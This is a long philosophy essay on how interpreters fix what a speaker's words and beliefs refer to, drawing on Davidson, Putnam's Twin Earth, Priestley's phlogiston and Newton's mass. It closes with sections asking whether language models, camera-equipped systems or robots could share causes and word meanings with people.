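In *The Metaphysics of Representation* (2020), Williams combined the two approaches. He used function to settle what perceptual experiences represent. He then held that the correct interpretation of a person's beliefs and desires is the one on which she responds best to reasons, given her experiences and actions. Chalmers, in *Interpretivism and Inferentialism*, places this view in the tradition of Ramsey, Davidson and Lewis.

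On Williams's account, naturalness matters because it affects how reasonable an interpretation makes a person out to be. Suppose the walker has seen three snakes strike and concludes that snakes strike. If his thought is about snakes, it sensibly explains what he saw. If it is about snakes and the grey cat from next door, he has drawn a conclusion about a cat from seeing three snakes. The first interpretation makes him out to be more reasonable, so it is better.

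In *Reply to Critics*, Williams (2021) uses the same reasoning against twisted interpretations. Like Montminy's, these interpretations change what concepts refer to without affecting whether any thought is true. Williams rejects them because the bizarre properties they assign to concepts can't explain anything, so a person who reasoned with those properties would be less reasonable.

The philosopher Imogen Dickie asked what happens in a world where ordinary properties don't explain anything either. She imagined Sally, who sees red balls turn upwards and concludes that all red balls do, but a demon with a tennis racket is hitting the balls at whim. Redness explains nothing in this world, so Dickie thought that Williams would have no reason to say that Sally is thinking about redness rather than some twisted alternative.

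Williams replied that an explanation can be good without being true. Sally has reasoned well from misleading evidence, which she would not have done if she had been thinking in terms of twisted properties. To defend this, he has to say that redness remains the right kind of property to use in explanations, even in a world where it explains nothing. That seems reasonable, because otherwise a hidden demon could change what Sally's thoughts are about without changing anything she could notice.

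Williams also doesn't think that simple beliefs require a public language. He imagines a creature without language that watches sheep enter a pen and shuts the gate after the eleventh. If the flock changes, the creature waits for a different number. He thinks we can credit it with a belief about how many sheep are in the pen. Davidson would deny this. But the creature has a use for the number and can get it wrong, so the example gives some reason to doubt Davidson's claim that thought requires language.

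### What could an interpreter learn?

Under the function rules, the walker's perceptual state has its object before anyone interprets him. An interpreter who learns more can correct her mistakes about that object, but she doesn't change it. Someone who sees kimu climbing a hill every morning, for example, might think they are looking out for snorf until she tests them with a red flag, but their state was about red all along.

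Lewis's rule gives a well-informed interpreter more opportunities to disagree with others. Suppose the walker has always called adders, grass snakes and slow worms "snakes". An interpreter who knows no zoology may take the word to apply to any long, legless reptile, which fits everything the walker has said. A zoologist knows that slow worms are lizards and that snakes share much of their anatomy and ancestry. If she concludes that being a snake is the more natural property, she has a reason to say that the walker means snakes and has been wrong about slow worms, much as people could be wrong about which liquids were water before they knew any chemistry.

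The zoologist hasn't changed what the walker's beliefs are about. If she is right, he had beliefs about snakes before she arrived, and the first interpreter misunderstood him. But naturalness is only part of Lewis's rule, and her interpretation also has to fit what he does. Suppose she shows him that slow worms can blink and snakes can't, and explains that slow worms are lizards. If he still calls slow worms snakes, his behaviour favours the broader meaning, which includes both. Knowing more zoology won't help her decide how much weight to give naturalness against that behaviour.

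On the parochial version, two interpreters who use different terms may rank the properties differently, even if they agree about all the zoology. We would then have to decide whether the walker's terms or the interpreter's should count.

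## Which cause would a much better-informed interpreter select?

In *A Coherence Theory of Truth and Knowledge* (1983), Davidson imagined an interpreter who knows everything about the world, including what does or would cause a speaker to accept any sentence of his language. Davidson held that she would use the same method as an interpreter who knows much less. In the plainest cases, she would take a belief to be about whatever causes it.

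The omniscient interpreter must still choose among the causes. Ignorance makes this choice somewhat easier for an ordinary interpreter. When a man says "Vache", she sees a cow, and few other conditions occur to her. The omniscient interpreter recognises every condition that was present. Suppose that every cow the man has met carried a rare gene. She knows this, so "a carrier of the gene is here" and "a cow is here" fit everything he has said so far equally well.

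The interpreter can rule out the gene because she also knows what the speaker would say in other circumstances, and he would say "Vache" to a cow without it. She uses her knowledge of the speaker to eliminate the extra candidates that her knowledge of the world gives her. Most real interpreters who know more than a speaker have only the knowledge of the world. A chemist who reads a diary from 1750 knows more about water than the diarist did, but can't ask the diarist anything.

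### What more knowledge can change

Suppose a trader holds up a green bowl and says it is jade, and an interpreter takes the bowl to a laboratory. What she learns about the bowl and the trader could change her interpretation in four ways.

- She may describe the same object in more detail. The bowl turns out to be a silicate of calcium, magnesium and iron, which is the stone she thought he meant.
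- She may find that his belief is false, because the bowl is dyed glass.
- She may assign his belief a different object. People use "jade" for two minerals, nephrite and jadeite. If she has been translating his word as "nephrite", and he goes on applying it to jadeite after someone explains the difference, she should change her translation.
- She may conclude that no single object fits what he believes. Perhaps half his stones are nephrite and half are jadeite, and he insists that jade is only one mineral.

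She can learn from the laboratory what the bowl is made of, but not which minerals the trader's word covers, because that depends on how he would treat them.

People can easily confuse a new description with a new object. An interpreter can also identify the right object and still misreport the belief. Hesperus and Phosphorus are both names for Venus, but if a shepherd expects to see Hesperus tonight and thinks that Phosphorus appears only in the morning, an astronomer shouldn't report that the shepherd expects to see Phosphorus.

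Likewise, even if the diarist's beliefs were about H₂O, it would be misleading to report that he believed H₂O was good for the roses, since he had never heard of hydrogen. A better-informed interpreter who uses words the speaker didn't have may still agree with everyone else about which object his beliefs are about.

### Water in 1750

The American philosopher Hilary Putnam argued that what a speaker's words mean can depend on a fact that nobody has yet discovered. Putnam (1973), in *Meaning and Reference*, described Twin Earth, a planet almost exactly like ours. People there speak English and use the word "water" for the clear liquid that fills their lakes and falls as rain. The liquid's formula is not H₂O but a much longer one, which Putnam abbreviated to XYZ. At normal temperatures and pressures, the liquid is indistinguishable from water. Visitors from Earth would at first suppose that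 "water" meant the same on both planets. After analysing the liquid, they would report that on Twin Earth the word means XYZ.

Putnam then moved the story back to 1750, when nobody on either planet knew this chemistry. Oscar lives on Earth and has an exact duplicate on Twin Earth, with the same feelings and inner speech. The twin has the same beliefs about "water" that Oscar has about water. Putnam held that Oscar's word nevertheless applied only to H₂O and his twin's only to XYZ. If he was right, a speaker's state of mind, described without reference to his surroundings, does not settle what his words apply to.

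Putnam thought that "water" already excluded XYZ in 1750, even though nobody could then have told the difference. He starts from how someone might explain the word. A man points to a glass and says "This is water". He means that anything is water if it is the same liquid as what is in the glass. He also assumes that the glass contains the same liquid as most of what he and his neighbours call water. If it contains gin instead, he won't want anyone to accept his explanation. Putnam thought that it could take any amount of scientific work to find out whether two samples are the same liquid. So a speaker in 1750 who called XYZ "water" would have wrongly supposed that it was the same liquid as the one in Lake Michigan. Chemists who later refused to call it water would have corrected his mistake without changing the meaning of his word.

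One attraction of this view is that people can keep talking about the same thing while their theories change. McDowell (2025) describes the alternative that, on a common reading, the historian of science Thomas Kuhn held: a theoretical term's meaning consists entirely of its definition and its connections with other such terms. On that view, scientists who change the definition are no longer talking about the same thing, and it becomes hard to say how the new theory conflicts with the old one.

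Putnam was writing about words, but the argument also applies to beliefs. Dierig explains in *Twin-Earth Externalism Revisited* that Burge adapted the story to show that a person's mental states depend on the physical environment. When Oscar accepts the sentence "There is water within one kilometre", he expresses a belief about water, but his twin, who accepts the same sentence, has no beliefs about water.

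### Davidson's doubt about molecules

Davidson agreed that two people could be physically alike and still mean different things, because the meaning of a word depends partly on where a speaker learned it. He compared this with sunburn. Two people's skin may be in exactly the same condition, but if the sun burned only one of them, only that person is sunburnt.

However, Davidson did not see why molecules had to make the difference. Perhaps "water" applies to anything enough like water to be odourless, drinkable and suitable for swimming and sailing. In that case XYZ is water, and Oscar could rightly have called it water on Twin Earth. The samples from which Oscar learned the word had many things in common, including being H₂O, being drinkable and coming from Earth. Davidson thought that how people group things determines which of these similarities is relevant, and in 1750 nobody grouped liquids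 by their molecules.

Verheggen adds that Putnam used the word "liquid" to say what "water" refers to, but did not explain how "liquid" got its own meaning. She also finds it puzzling that beliefs about microstructure should have a special role in fixing what a word means for speakers who have no such beliefs. She suspects that Putnam assumed the world was already divided into kinds, so that words only had to be attached to them.

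Putnam has a good reply to the point about beliefs. He holds that the liquid's microstructure matters because Oscar intends to talk about whatever is the same liquid as his samples. Oscar can intend this without knowing any chemistry, just as a detective can look for whoever left the footprints without knowing who it was. But this reply works only if Oscar had that intention. *Twin Earth, Dry Earth, and Knowing the Width of Water* quotes the philosopher Paul Boghossian's condition that "water" must be intended to express the concept of a natural kind, because otherwise the difference between the two liquids doesn't matter to its meaning. It wouldn't matter if, for example, Oscar used "water" only for something to drink and wash in.

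Chemistry may not settle what counts as the same liquid either. Putnam said that liquids are the same if they share their important physical properties, but this leaves open which properties are important. Heavy water, for example, contains a form of hydrogen with an extra neutron. It looks like ordinary water, but it is about a tenth denser, so its ice sinks in tap water. A mouse that drank nothing else would die. A chemist can know all this and still have to decide whether heavy water is the same liquid as ordinary water.

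Kripke, who defended a similar theory, thought that kinds have essences, and an essence would settle the question. *Externalism without Essentialism* rejects essences because they don't fit how scientists classify things, and argues that without them Putnam can't support his verdict about Twin Earth. Lewis's ranking of natural properties might favour H₂O, but an interpreter would still have to weigh that against how Oscar used the word.

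Davidson's remarks are not entirely consistent. In *Knowing One's Own Mind*, he wrote that if the twins changed planets, each would be wrong to say "Here's a glass of water". This is Putnam's verdict, and it is false if "water" covers anything odourless and drinkable. Perhaps Davidson accepted it only for the sake of argument, since he says in the same essay that his point doesn't depend on how we resolve such cases.

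Some philosophers concluded that, if Putnam is right, a chemist knows better than Oscar what Oscar believes. Davidson thought this was a mistake. Whatever fixes the content of Oscar's belief about the glass also fixes the content of his belief about what he believes. When he says "I believe that this is water", he uses "water" with the same meaning as when he says "This is water", so he can't have picked out the wrong belief. The chemist knows more about the liquid and may know that one of Oscar's beliefs is false, but that doesn't mean Oscar doesn't know what he believes.

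### Priestley's air and Newton's mass

Twin Earth is imaginary, but historians of science often do know more than the scientists they interpret. In the eighteenth century, many chemists thought that burning materials gave off a substance, phlogiston, which the surrounding air absorbed. In the 1770s, the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated a red compound of mercury and collected a gas in which a candle burned with unusual vigour and a mouse survived longer than he expected. He concluded that the gas was ordinary air without its phlogiston and called it "dephlogisticated air".

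Phlogiston doesn't exist, so strictly nothing fits the description "dephlogisticated air". But the gas in Priestley's jar was mostly oxygen. He reported that he had breathed dephlogisticated air and that his chest felt light afterwards, and we would naturally say he was telling the truth about oxygen.

The philosopher Philip Kitcher argued in 1978 that Priestley's term referred to different things on different occasions. It referred to oxygen when Priestley used it because of his dealings with the gas in the jar, and to nothing when he used it for whatever remains when air loses its phlogiston. To decide which applies, an interpreter should ask what best explains why Priestley said what he did, given his beliefs and purposes.

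This is a sensible way to read the report about breathing, but many other sentences are harder. Priestley believed that the gas in the jar was air without phlogiston, so he had no reason to choose between meaning the gas and meaning air without phlogiston. Suppose he says that dephlogisticated air keeps a candle burning because it has so much room for phlogiston. He is talking about both his jar and his theory. If the interpreter decides that he meant oxygen whenever this makes him right, she is sorting his sentences by her own chemistry, when she was supposed to sort them by what he had in mind.

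Hartry Field discussed a different problem in *Theory Change and the Indeterminacy of Reference* (1973). Isaac Newton believed that a body's momentum is its mass multiplied by its velocity, and that its mass doesn't depend on its speed. According to the theory of relativity, no quantity has both properties. Multiplying a body's relativistic mass by its velocity gives its momentum, but relativistic mass increases with speed. Rest mass stays the same at any speed, but the momentum of a moving body is greater than its rest mass multiplied by its velocity.

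Relativistic mass is m₀/√(1 − v²/c²), where m₀ is the rest mass, v the speed and c the speed of light. At 60% of the speed of light, it is 1.25 times the rest mass. At the Earth's orbital speed, about 30 kilometres a second, the two differ by about five parts in a billion, or five milligrams in a tonne, which Newton had no way to detect.

Field concluded that Newton's word "mass" partially denoted both rest mass and relativistic mass. A sentence containing the word is true if it is true on both readings, false if it is false on both, and otherwise neither. "The Sun has more mass than the Earth" is true on both readings. "Making a body go faster doesn't change its mass" is true of rest mass but false of relativistic mass, so it is neither true nor false.

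An interpreter who knew only Newton's physics could easily translate his word "mass". An interpreter who knows relativity has difficulty because she distinguishes two quantities where Newton recognized one, and learning more physics won't remove that difficulty. Unlike Montminy's choice between bananas and stimulations from bananas, the choice between the two masses affects whether some of Newton's beliefs were true.

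Most physicists now use "mass" for rest mass, so they might want to read Newton's beliefs about mass as being about rest mass. But many physicists in the early twentieth century used the word for relativistic mass and would have taken his beliefs to be about that instead, although they agreed with today's physicists about how bodies behave.

### The aeroplane and the zebra

What should an interpreter say if a speaker's current habits don't show which of two objects he means, but his later habits will? Jackman (1999), in *We Live Forwards but Understand Backwards*, discusses a case adapted from the philosopher Mark Wilson. Edwin lives on an isolated island where every flying thing is a bird and every bird flies. The islanders call these creatures "aves". Edwin believes that only aves can fly and that all aves are living things.

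One day an aeroplane arrives. If Edwin first sees it in the sky, he calls it an ave, and when it lands he concludes that not all aves are alive. If he first sees it on the ground, he says it isn't an ave, and when it takes off he concludes that aves aren't the only things that can fly. In both cases he thinks he is using the word as he always has.

An omniscient interpreter would have known both of these facts about Edwin before the aeroplane arrived. In the case of the cows, knowing what the speaker would say helped her rule out the gene. It doesn't help here, because what Edwin would say depends on where he first sees the aeroplane.

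Jackman thinks that Edwin's later usage helps to fix what he meant all along. If Edwin comes to use "ave" for flying things, the word always meant flying things, and his earlier belief that all aves are alive was false. But later usage can only select a meaning that preserves enough of Edwin's firmly held beliefs and habits, and no rival meaning may preserve significantly more. "Bird" and "flying thing" both meet these conditions, but "fish" doesn't.

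Jackman also gives a real example. Around 1820, naturalists introduced the name "Grant's zebra" for a kind of zebra found in Kenya. A few years later, they gave the name "Chapman's zebra" to a different-looking kind in what is now Zimbabwe. They then discovered that both belong to a single species, and that they interbreed near the Zambezi river, where one kind gradually shades into the other. If the naturalists had explored the Zambezi before they reached deepest Zimbabwe, they would probably have used "Grant's zebra" for the whole species. The Kenyan zebras have striped feet and the Zimbabwean ones don't. Jackman thinks that if someone said in 1820 that Grant's zebra has striped feet, the remark was true, but it would have been false if the naturalists had later taken the other route.

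Jackman denies that this would let explorers change the past, because the connection isn't causal. If a general says that today's battle is the final battle of the war, later events determine whether the remark is true, and nobody thinks they cause anything earlier. The general's remark has a clear meaning on the day, but Jackman claims, more surprisingly, that later events can also determine what someone was saying. If the future is open, there was no settled fact in 1820 about what "Grant's zebra" meant, although there is one now.

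Only some later changes in usage affect what speakers meant earlier. In *Temporal Externalism, Deference, and Our Ordinary Linguistic Practice*, Jackman distinguishes changes people make for epistemic reasons, roughly to get things right, from changes they make for practical reasons. If the islanders started calling aeroplanes "aves" to please a pilot, that practical change would not affect what they had meant before.

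Jackman's main argument is that we treat past remarks as more definite than their use at the time could have made them. In *Temporal externalism, conceptual continuity, meaning, and use*, he says that someone who accepts these judgements must either count future use among the facts that fix meaning or deny that use ultimately fixes it. He prefers to include future use.

We could instead reject the judgements and say that the meaning of "ave" was undecided until the aeroplane came. This seems to me a better account of Edwin, because he would have been equally sure that he had always meant birds if he had first seen the aeroplane on the ground. His confidence is therefore poor evidence of what he meant. The drawback is that it would also be undecided whether many ordinary words apply to things nobody has met yet, but that seems acceptable.

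### Four rules compared

The table shows which object each of four rules assigns in these cases. The interpreter is a present-day scientist who relies on her own similarity classes.

| Word | The speaker's own discriminations | Hidden nature | The interpreter's similarity classes | Later usage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Water" in 1750 | Any liquid that passes for water, including XYZ | H₂O | H₂O | H₂O, at least in chemistry |
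| Priestley's "dephlogisticated air" | A gas in which candles burn brightly and mice can live | Oxygen | Oxygen | No answer, since chemists dropped the term |
| Newton's "mass" | Undecided between the two quantities | Undecided, since both quantities are real | Rest mass | Relativistic mass for many physicists a century ago, mostly rest mass now |
| "Ave" before the aeroplane | Undecided between birds and flying things | Birds, if the word aims at a biological kind | Birds | Birds or flying things, depending on how Edwin first sees an aeroplane |
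| "Grant's zebra" in 1820 | Undecided between the Kenyan race and the species | The species, if interbreeding is what matters | The Kenyan race | The Kenyan race |

The interpreter's own similarity classes give a definite answer in every row, even though the speaker's habits had not settled the matter in three of them. That is a reason to distrust those classes as a guide. Appealing to hidden nature works well for Priestley's gas, where the jar held one substance to find. It doesn't help with Newton, and it gives an answer for the zebras only after someone has decided which biological facts matter.

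### How ordinary people classify water

Putnam relied on his own judgement that XYZ isn't water. Psychologists and philosophers have since asked other people about similar cases, and the answers are more mixed.

For *Water Is Not H₂O* (1994), the psychologist Barbara Malt asked people to estimate how much H₂O various liquids contain. They thought tea was about 90% H₂O and swamp water only about 70%, yet people call swamp water, but not tea, a kind of water. Malt found that a liquid's source, location and use also affected whether people counted it as water.

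Kevin Tobia, George Newman and Joshua Knobe reported four experiments on the Twin Earth case in *Water Is and Is Not H₂O* (2020). Participants tended to think that the liquid on Twin Earth was water in one sense but not in another. The researchers concluded that people have two standards for belonging to a natural kind, one based on hidden causes and the other on observable features.

Jussi Haukioja, Mons Nyquist and Jussi Jylkkä reached a related result in *Reports from Twin Earth* (2021). In their three experiments, both the appearance and the underlying nature of a sample affected whether people applied a familiar word to it. People were more willing to use the word the more closely a sample resembled the standard ones.

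Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon used an example closer to Priestley's in *Ambiguous Reference* (2016). They told people about the catoblepas, an animal that medieval writers described as having scales on its back and a deadly gaze. No such animal exists, but the reports came from encounters with wildebeest. People tended to reject the statement "Catoblepas exist", but those given the statement "Catoblepas are wildebeest" tended to agree with it. Both answers make sense if the word sometimes refers to whatever fits the description and sometimes to whatever animal prompted the reports. This supports Kitcher's suggestion that one term can refer in different ways on different occasions.

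These experiments count against the idea that hidden nature alone determines what people mean by "water" today. They are weaker evidence about what people meant in 1750, because the participants had grown up hearing that water is H₂O. The catoblepas results also suggest that an interpreter should word her questions carefully, since the wording may determine which answer a speaker gives.

### What can the speaker tell apart?

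Under the principle of correspondence, one half of the principle of charity, an interpreter should assume that a speaker is responding to what she would respond to in his place. This works well when the two have similar senses and knowledge. If the interpreter notices a cow but not its genes, the speaker has probably done the same. The assumption becomes risky when she notices much more than he does.

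Suppose the interpreter can see ultraviolet light, as bees can. A gardener has called a hundred flowers "yellow". Ninety of them reflect ultraviolet and ten don't, so the interpreter sees two colours, as different to her as red and green are to most people. If she assumes that he says "yellow" in response to the colour she most often sees when he says it, she will conclude that he was wrong about ten flowers. But if she checks which flowers he can tell apart, she will find that he can't distinguish the ten from the ninety. When she shows him an ultraviolet photograph of the flowers, he says that all hundred are still yellow. It makes more sense to conclude that his word covers both colours and that he has made no mistakes.

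This is broadly consistent with Davidson's view. Verheggen notes that Davidson came to insist that charity should make a speaker as intelligible as possible, which may not mean giving the speaker the interpreter's own beliefs. An interpreter makes the gardener harder to understand by crediting him with a concept of a colour he can't see, and then with errors he could never have noticed.

But the interpreter can't consider only what the speaker can tell apart without help. Putnam said he couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" applied only to elms because he relied on other people who could recognise them. He called this the division of linguistic labour. Likewise, most people who buy gold rings rely on experts to tell whether the metal is gold. In a similar example from Davidson, a person knows from books that guanacos and llamas are different animals, but says "That's a guanaco"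 whenever he sees a llama. Llamas regularly cause his remark, but he falsely believes that the animal is a guanaco.

Neither Putnam nor the gardener can see the difference the interpreter sees. But Putnam would take back "That's an elm" if a botanist told him the tree was a beech, while the gardener would not take back "yellow". So the interpreter needs to find out which distinctions the speaker would treat as relevant once someone explained them, and whose word he would accept.

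How much he should defer to experts is a further question. Davidson admitted that he had once thought arthritis was joint inflammation caused only by calcium deposits. When a doctor told him he had gout, he did not believe he had arthritis, although gout is a form of it. Burge held that in such a case the speaker's word still means what it means in his community. Davidson replied that if he and a better-informed friend both said that Carl had arthritis, someone who passed this on to a distant doctor should add that Davidson thought calcium deposits had to be the cause. Otherwise, the doctor might draw the wrong conclusion about Carl.

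Davidson seems right about the report, but it doesn't follow that his belief was about a different disease, because he was apparently willing to revise his view to fit the medical facts. An interpreter who knows more medicine can take the belief to be about arthritis and still mention the calcium, just as the astronomer can identify the right planet and still call it Hesperus.

Explaining a distinction to someone can also change how he uses a word. Chinese craftsmen had carved nephrite for thousands of years before jadeite began to arrive from Burma in large quantities in the eighteenth century. People came to call both stones jade. If a mineralogist had told the carvers beforehand that jade was a single mineral, they might have refused to call the new stone jade.

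One way to check whether an interpreter is adding a distinction of her own is to explain the same facts in a different order. We could tell one group of people from 1750 about the composition of XYZ before they tasted it, and let another group drink it for a year before telling them. If both groups said that it wasn't water, this would be good evidence that their word had never applied to XYZ. If the first group said that it wasn't water and the second said that there were two kinds of water, their use of the word had probably not settled whether XYZ counted. An interpreter who reported that their beliefs had always been about H₂O alone would then be adding that distinction herself.

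## Can an AI system be the second participant?

The woman at the gate could describe her cow to an AI system on her phone, and it would answer. She doesn't need it to give her words a meaning, since other people did that long ago. But if Davidson was right about what a second creature contributes, an AI system might be able to contribute it too. His argument makes four demands on a second participant:

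- It must respond to the same causes as the speaker, by a route that doesn't run through her.
- It must group those causes, and her responses to them, much as she does.
- Each must be able to observe the other's responses and connect them with things around them.
- They must communicate, and each must treat the other as someone who can be wrong.

Two lionesses hunting together meet all of these demands except communication.

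### Davidson on thinking machines

In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test for machines in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a person and a computer and tries to tell which is which. Davidson (1990), in *Turing's Test*, simplified this by replacing the person and the computer with a single hidden object, and asked whether the interrogator could find out if it was thinking.

Suppose that the object answers in faultless English. Davidson agreed that thought must be responsible for such answers, but it might be a programmer's thought. The interrogator sees only words, so he can't discover what connects them with things in the world. Unlike the critics who often complain that Turing looked only at outward behaviour, Davidson thought the interrogator needed to see more of it. He wanted the interrogator to watch the machine deal with things that both of them perceive.

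Even that might not be enough, since a machine with the right sensors could be built to say "That's a dog" whenever a dog was in range. Davidson thought that a machine that had never encountered a dog could not mean dog by "dog". We can assume that a person who uses the word correctly learned it from dogs in the usual way, but we have to watch a machine for longer or find out how it came to respond as it does.

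In another essay, *Representation and Interpretation*, Davidson wrote that it didn't matter whether a thinker was born or built, or whether it was made of flesh, silicon or "reconstituted orange juice". Size and shape mattered only if they got in the way of communication. But a thinker did need many connected beliefs. A computer that stores the time of a flight from Turin to London doesn't know when the flight leaves if it has no idea what a flight is. This was a fair point about the computers of the time, but today's systems can explain flights and Turin at length, so a lack of connected information is no longer the obvious obstacle.

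Davidson also denied that we could find out what a machine thinks by reading its program, because the program doesn't specify what its elements represent. Someone who copied a person molecule by molecule could know all of the copy's chemistry without knowing any of its opinions. So engineers who can inspect every number inside an AI system still have to interpret it to find out what it thinks.

Davidson took a similar view of machines in *Externalisms*. We say a machine can distinguish shapes and colours because it reacts alike to things we find alike, but he thought it could do this without having any concepts. His claim that we couldn't learn words from creatures very unlike us also seems to count against AI systems, which have no childhood, no hunger and usually no body.

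But Ludwig argues that thinkers with other senses and needs might notice quite different things from us, and he sees no way to limit in advance how different these could be. Davidson held that anything we couldn't interpret would not count as thought. Ludwig replies that this assumes a creature has concepts only if we could establish that it does, and that this assumption is as doubtful as the conclusion.

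Ludwig seems right about thinkers in general, but Davidson's more modest remark about learning words still holds. A child could hardly learn "red" from a teacher who noticed only magnetic fields, however intelligent the teacher was. The two need to notice enough of the same things, but they don't need the same sense organs. Davidson pointed out that blind people can perceive the same things as sighted people. So we have to find out by experiment whether an AI system is too unlike us to take part.

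### Cows or sentences about cows?

A language model is a program that has learned to predict the next piece of a text from what came before. Suppose the woman types "There's a cow in the field" to a model that has learned only from text, and it replies "Is it a Jersey?" The cow helped cause this reply, but only by causing the woman to type. If we exclude the route through the other participant, as we had to do with the mother and child, the model has no causal connection to this cow.

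The statistical test for a common cause gives the same result. Once we know what the woman typed, learning whether she saw a real cow or a plaster one doesn't help us further predict the model's output, so her sentence screens off the cow from that output.

The model does share some causes with her. She learned to use "cow" partly from what other people said, and the model learned to use it entirely from what people wrote. So the nearest cause they share may be other people's sentences. The model can still correct her. If she writes that the cow must be ill because it has no upper front teeth, the model can reply that no cow has them. But if she has mistaken a plaster cow for a real one, the model can't detect that.

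Philosophers disagree about whether the model's word "cow" refers to cows at all. Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, argue that some models' words do refer to things in the world. They think an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing and if evolution, learning or training selected it because it carries that information.

Some argue that a model can get information about things through text. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, but they can talk about it because they have heard or read about it. On this view, a model likewise receives people's testimony and passes it on.

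The condition about selection is harder to meet, because a model that only predicts text succeeds whenever it predicts the right words, true or false. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that further training can give a model the function of stating facts. Developers ask people to rank the model's answers, usually by truthfulness among other things, and then train it to give answers that people would rank highly. Its success then depends partly on how the world is.

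However, the training rewards answers that the raters believe to be true. If the raters all share a false belief about cows, the model will learn to repeat it. So we could describe the model's function as producing what raters accept, which is the distance problem again, with the raters' opinions as the nearer cause. Coelho Mollo and Millière could borrow Neander's answer and say that the developers wanted the raters' approval only as a means to true answers. This reply is reasonable, but it makes the model's function depend on what its developers wanted. Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees with Coelho Mollo and Millière about which kind of connection with the world matters, but maintains that the problem remains unsolved.

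Søgaard (2025), in *Do Language Models Have Semantics?*, distinguishes five positions in this debate:

- Models have no grasp of meaning at all.
- They grasp how words relate to other words, such as that a cow is an animal, but their words don't refer to anything.
- Their words refer because the model's internal arrangement of concepts matches the structure of the world.
- Their words refer because the model belongs to a chain of speakers who have passed the words on.
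- Only chatbots' words refer, because people's feedback helped to train them.

Søgaard argues that a model's words refer both through the model's internal structure and through chains of speakers. A colour word, for example, might get its reference mainly from structure and a proper name mainly from a chain. In support of structure, he points out that models of different languages arrange their words so similarly that researchers can match up the vocabularies without any translated examples. But this matching connects one set of representations with another, and Søgaard calls it only weak reference. Coelho Mollo and Millière think structure isn't enough by itself, because we can match almost any two structures if we are free to choose how.

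Søgaard also objects to the view that only chatbots' words refer. Suppose a model is already so good that the extra chatbot training leaves it unchanged. On that view, the trained copy's words would refer and the untrained copy's wouldn't, although the two are identical. Davidson would not have found this absurd, since he thought that two people with identical skin could differ in whether they were sunburnt. But the example raises the question of why the training should matter if it didn't change the model.

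Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) reach the opposite conclusion from Søgaard in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*. They argue that words have a meaning on a particular occasion only if the speaker has suitable intentions, and that language models have none. In one of their examples, Sita mistakes a piece of sports equipment stuck in a window for the flying animal and says "A bat is stuck in the window". Everyone else can see what it is and takes her to be talking about the equipment, yet what she said seems false. So her intention, rather than her listeners' interpretation, determines which kind of bat she was talking about.

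They give several reasons for thinking that a model has no such intention. One is that it converts "bat" into the same list of numbers whichever kind of bat the text is about. This is true only of the list it starts with. As the model processes a sentence, it computes new lists that depend on the surrounding words. If someone tells a chatbot that a bat is stuck in her window and flapping, it will suggest calling a wildlife rescuer, so something inside it has distinguished the animal from the sports equipment.

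Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow that a speaker's intention can be a connection between an internal representation and what she says, and need not be a conscious thought. If so, we can investigate whether a model has intentions by looking for such representations and changing them. Their better argument is that a model is trained only to predict the next piece of text, so its internal states may represent facts about text rather than facts about bats.

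A model might not need intentions about bats if it used words as its community does. Mandelkern and Linzen describe Lucy, who reads on an unreliable website that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic. Gödel proved it, and Lucy knows nothing else about Peano, but when she repeats the claim she says something false about Peano. Hattiangadi and Schoubye reply that even borrowing a name requires an intention. Kripke remarked that if he heard the name "Napoleon" and gave it to his pet aardvark, he would not be referring to the emperor.

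Whether a text-only model's words refer to cows matters less to triangulation than it first seems, because either way the model hasn't responded to the cow in the field independently of the woman. It is like a man who has only read about cows, who can talk about them but can't help her find out whether there is one in the field. The model can be one of her sources of information, but it can't provide the second line to the cow.

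### Cameras and robots

If she points her phone's camera at the field, the system gets information about the cow that doesn't come through her. Light from the cow reaches the camera and her eyes separately, so the cow is a common cause of what she says and what the system says. The system might notice a seam in the plaster that she has missed. This depends on the camera showing the field. If she and the system both look at an old photograph instead, they share a picture of a cow, and neither can examine the cow from another side.

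Coelho Mollo and Millière don't think that taking in images is enough to make a system's states represent things in the world. CLIP, a model from 2021, learned to match photographs with captions. It succeeded whenever it paired a photograph with the right caption, so they think it may represent only patterns in pictures and text. For the same reason, a language model doesn't acquire new powers of reference merely by being connected to a robot that carries out its commands.

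Their example of a system that does better is a simulated agent that Felix Hill and colleagues trained in 2020. It explored a virtual room, and when it looked at an object it received a sentence such as "This is a dax". The researchers then moved the objects around, told it to pick up the dax, and rewarded it only if it picked up the right one, so its success depended on the object.

Similar training now takes place with real objects. Coelho Mollo and Millière point to models such as Google's Gemini Robotics, which learn from images, language, the positions of a robot's joints and the movements it makes. Such a model keeps the internal states that help it act successfully. If a robot running one of these models is packing car parts and mistakes a shadow for a bracket, its hand closes on nothing, regardless of what people have written about brackets.

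A worker beside the robot sees the same bracket from another angle and would also notice if it fell. The worker and robot meet the demand for shared causes as well as two people do, and they meet much of Davidson's demand for a history if the robot's model has learned from handling real parts. If engineers copy the model into a new robot, the copy has never handled anything. But unlike Swampman, which was created by accident, the copy responds as it does because of what the original learned. Its responses therefore trace back to things of the right kind, as Davidson required of thoughts. It is less clear whether he would have counted this history as the copy's own.

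The robot might be sorting the parts by outline, shine or place on the shelf, so its success at picking up brackets doesn't show what it treats as alike. Coelho Mollo and Millière think AI systems may represent features of the world that don't correspond to human concepts, because these systems learn so differently from people.

### Do people and machines group things alike?

*ImageNet-trained CNNs Are Biased Towards Texture* (2019), by Robert Geirhos and colleagues, shows how people and neural networks can use the same words but group things differently. The networks it examines had learned to classify photographs from more than a million examples labelled by people, and they usually gave ordinary photographs the labels that people would. But a cat in a photograph has both a cat's shape and a cat's fur, so a network could label it correctly by using either.

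The researchers separated the two features by making 1,280 images that combined the shape of one kind of thing with the texture of another, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. People and networks sorted the images into 16 categories. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people chose the shape about 96% of the time. ResNet-50, a widely used network, chose the shape only 22% of the time and usually called the cat an elephant. This is an example of the aspect problem, because people had supplied all the labels, but the labels did not specify which feature the network should use.

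The difference shrank when the researchers trained the same network on pictures with scrambled textures, after which it chose the shape 81% of the time. Later models chose the shape even more often without being trained on such pictures. Mostafa Dehghani and colleagues reported a model that did so 87% of the time in *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (2023). In the same year, Priyank Jaini, Kevin Clark and Geirhos turned Imagen, a system for generating images, into a classifier and found that it chose the shape 99% of the time, slightly more often than people.

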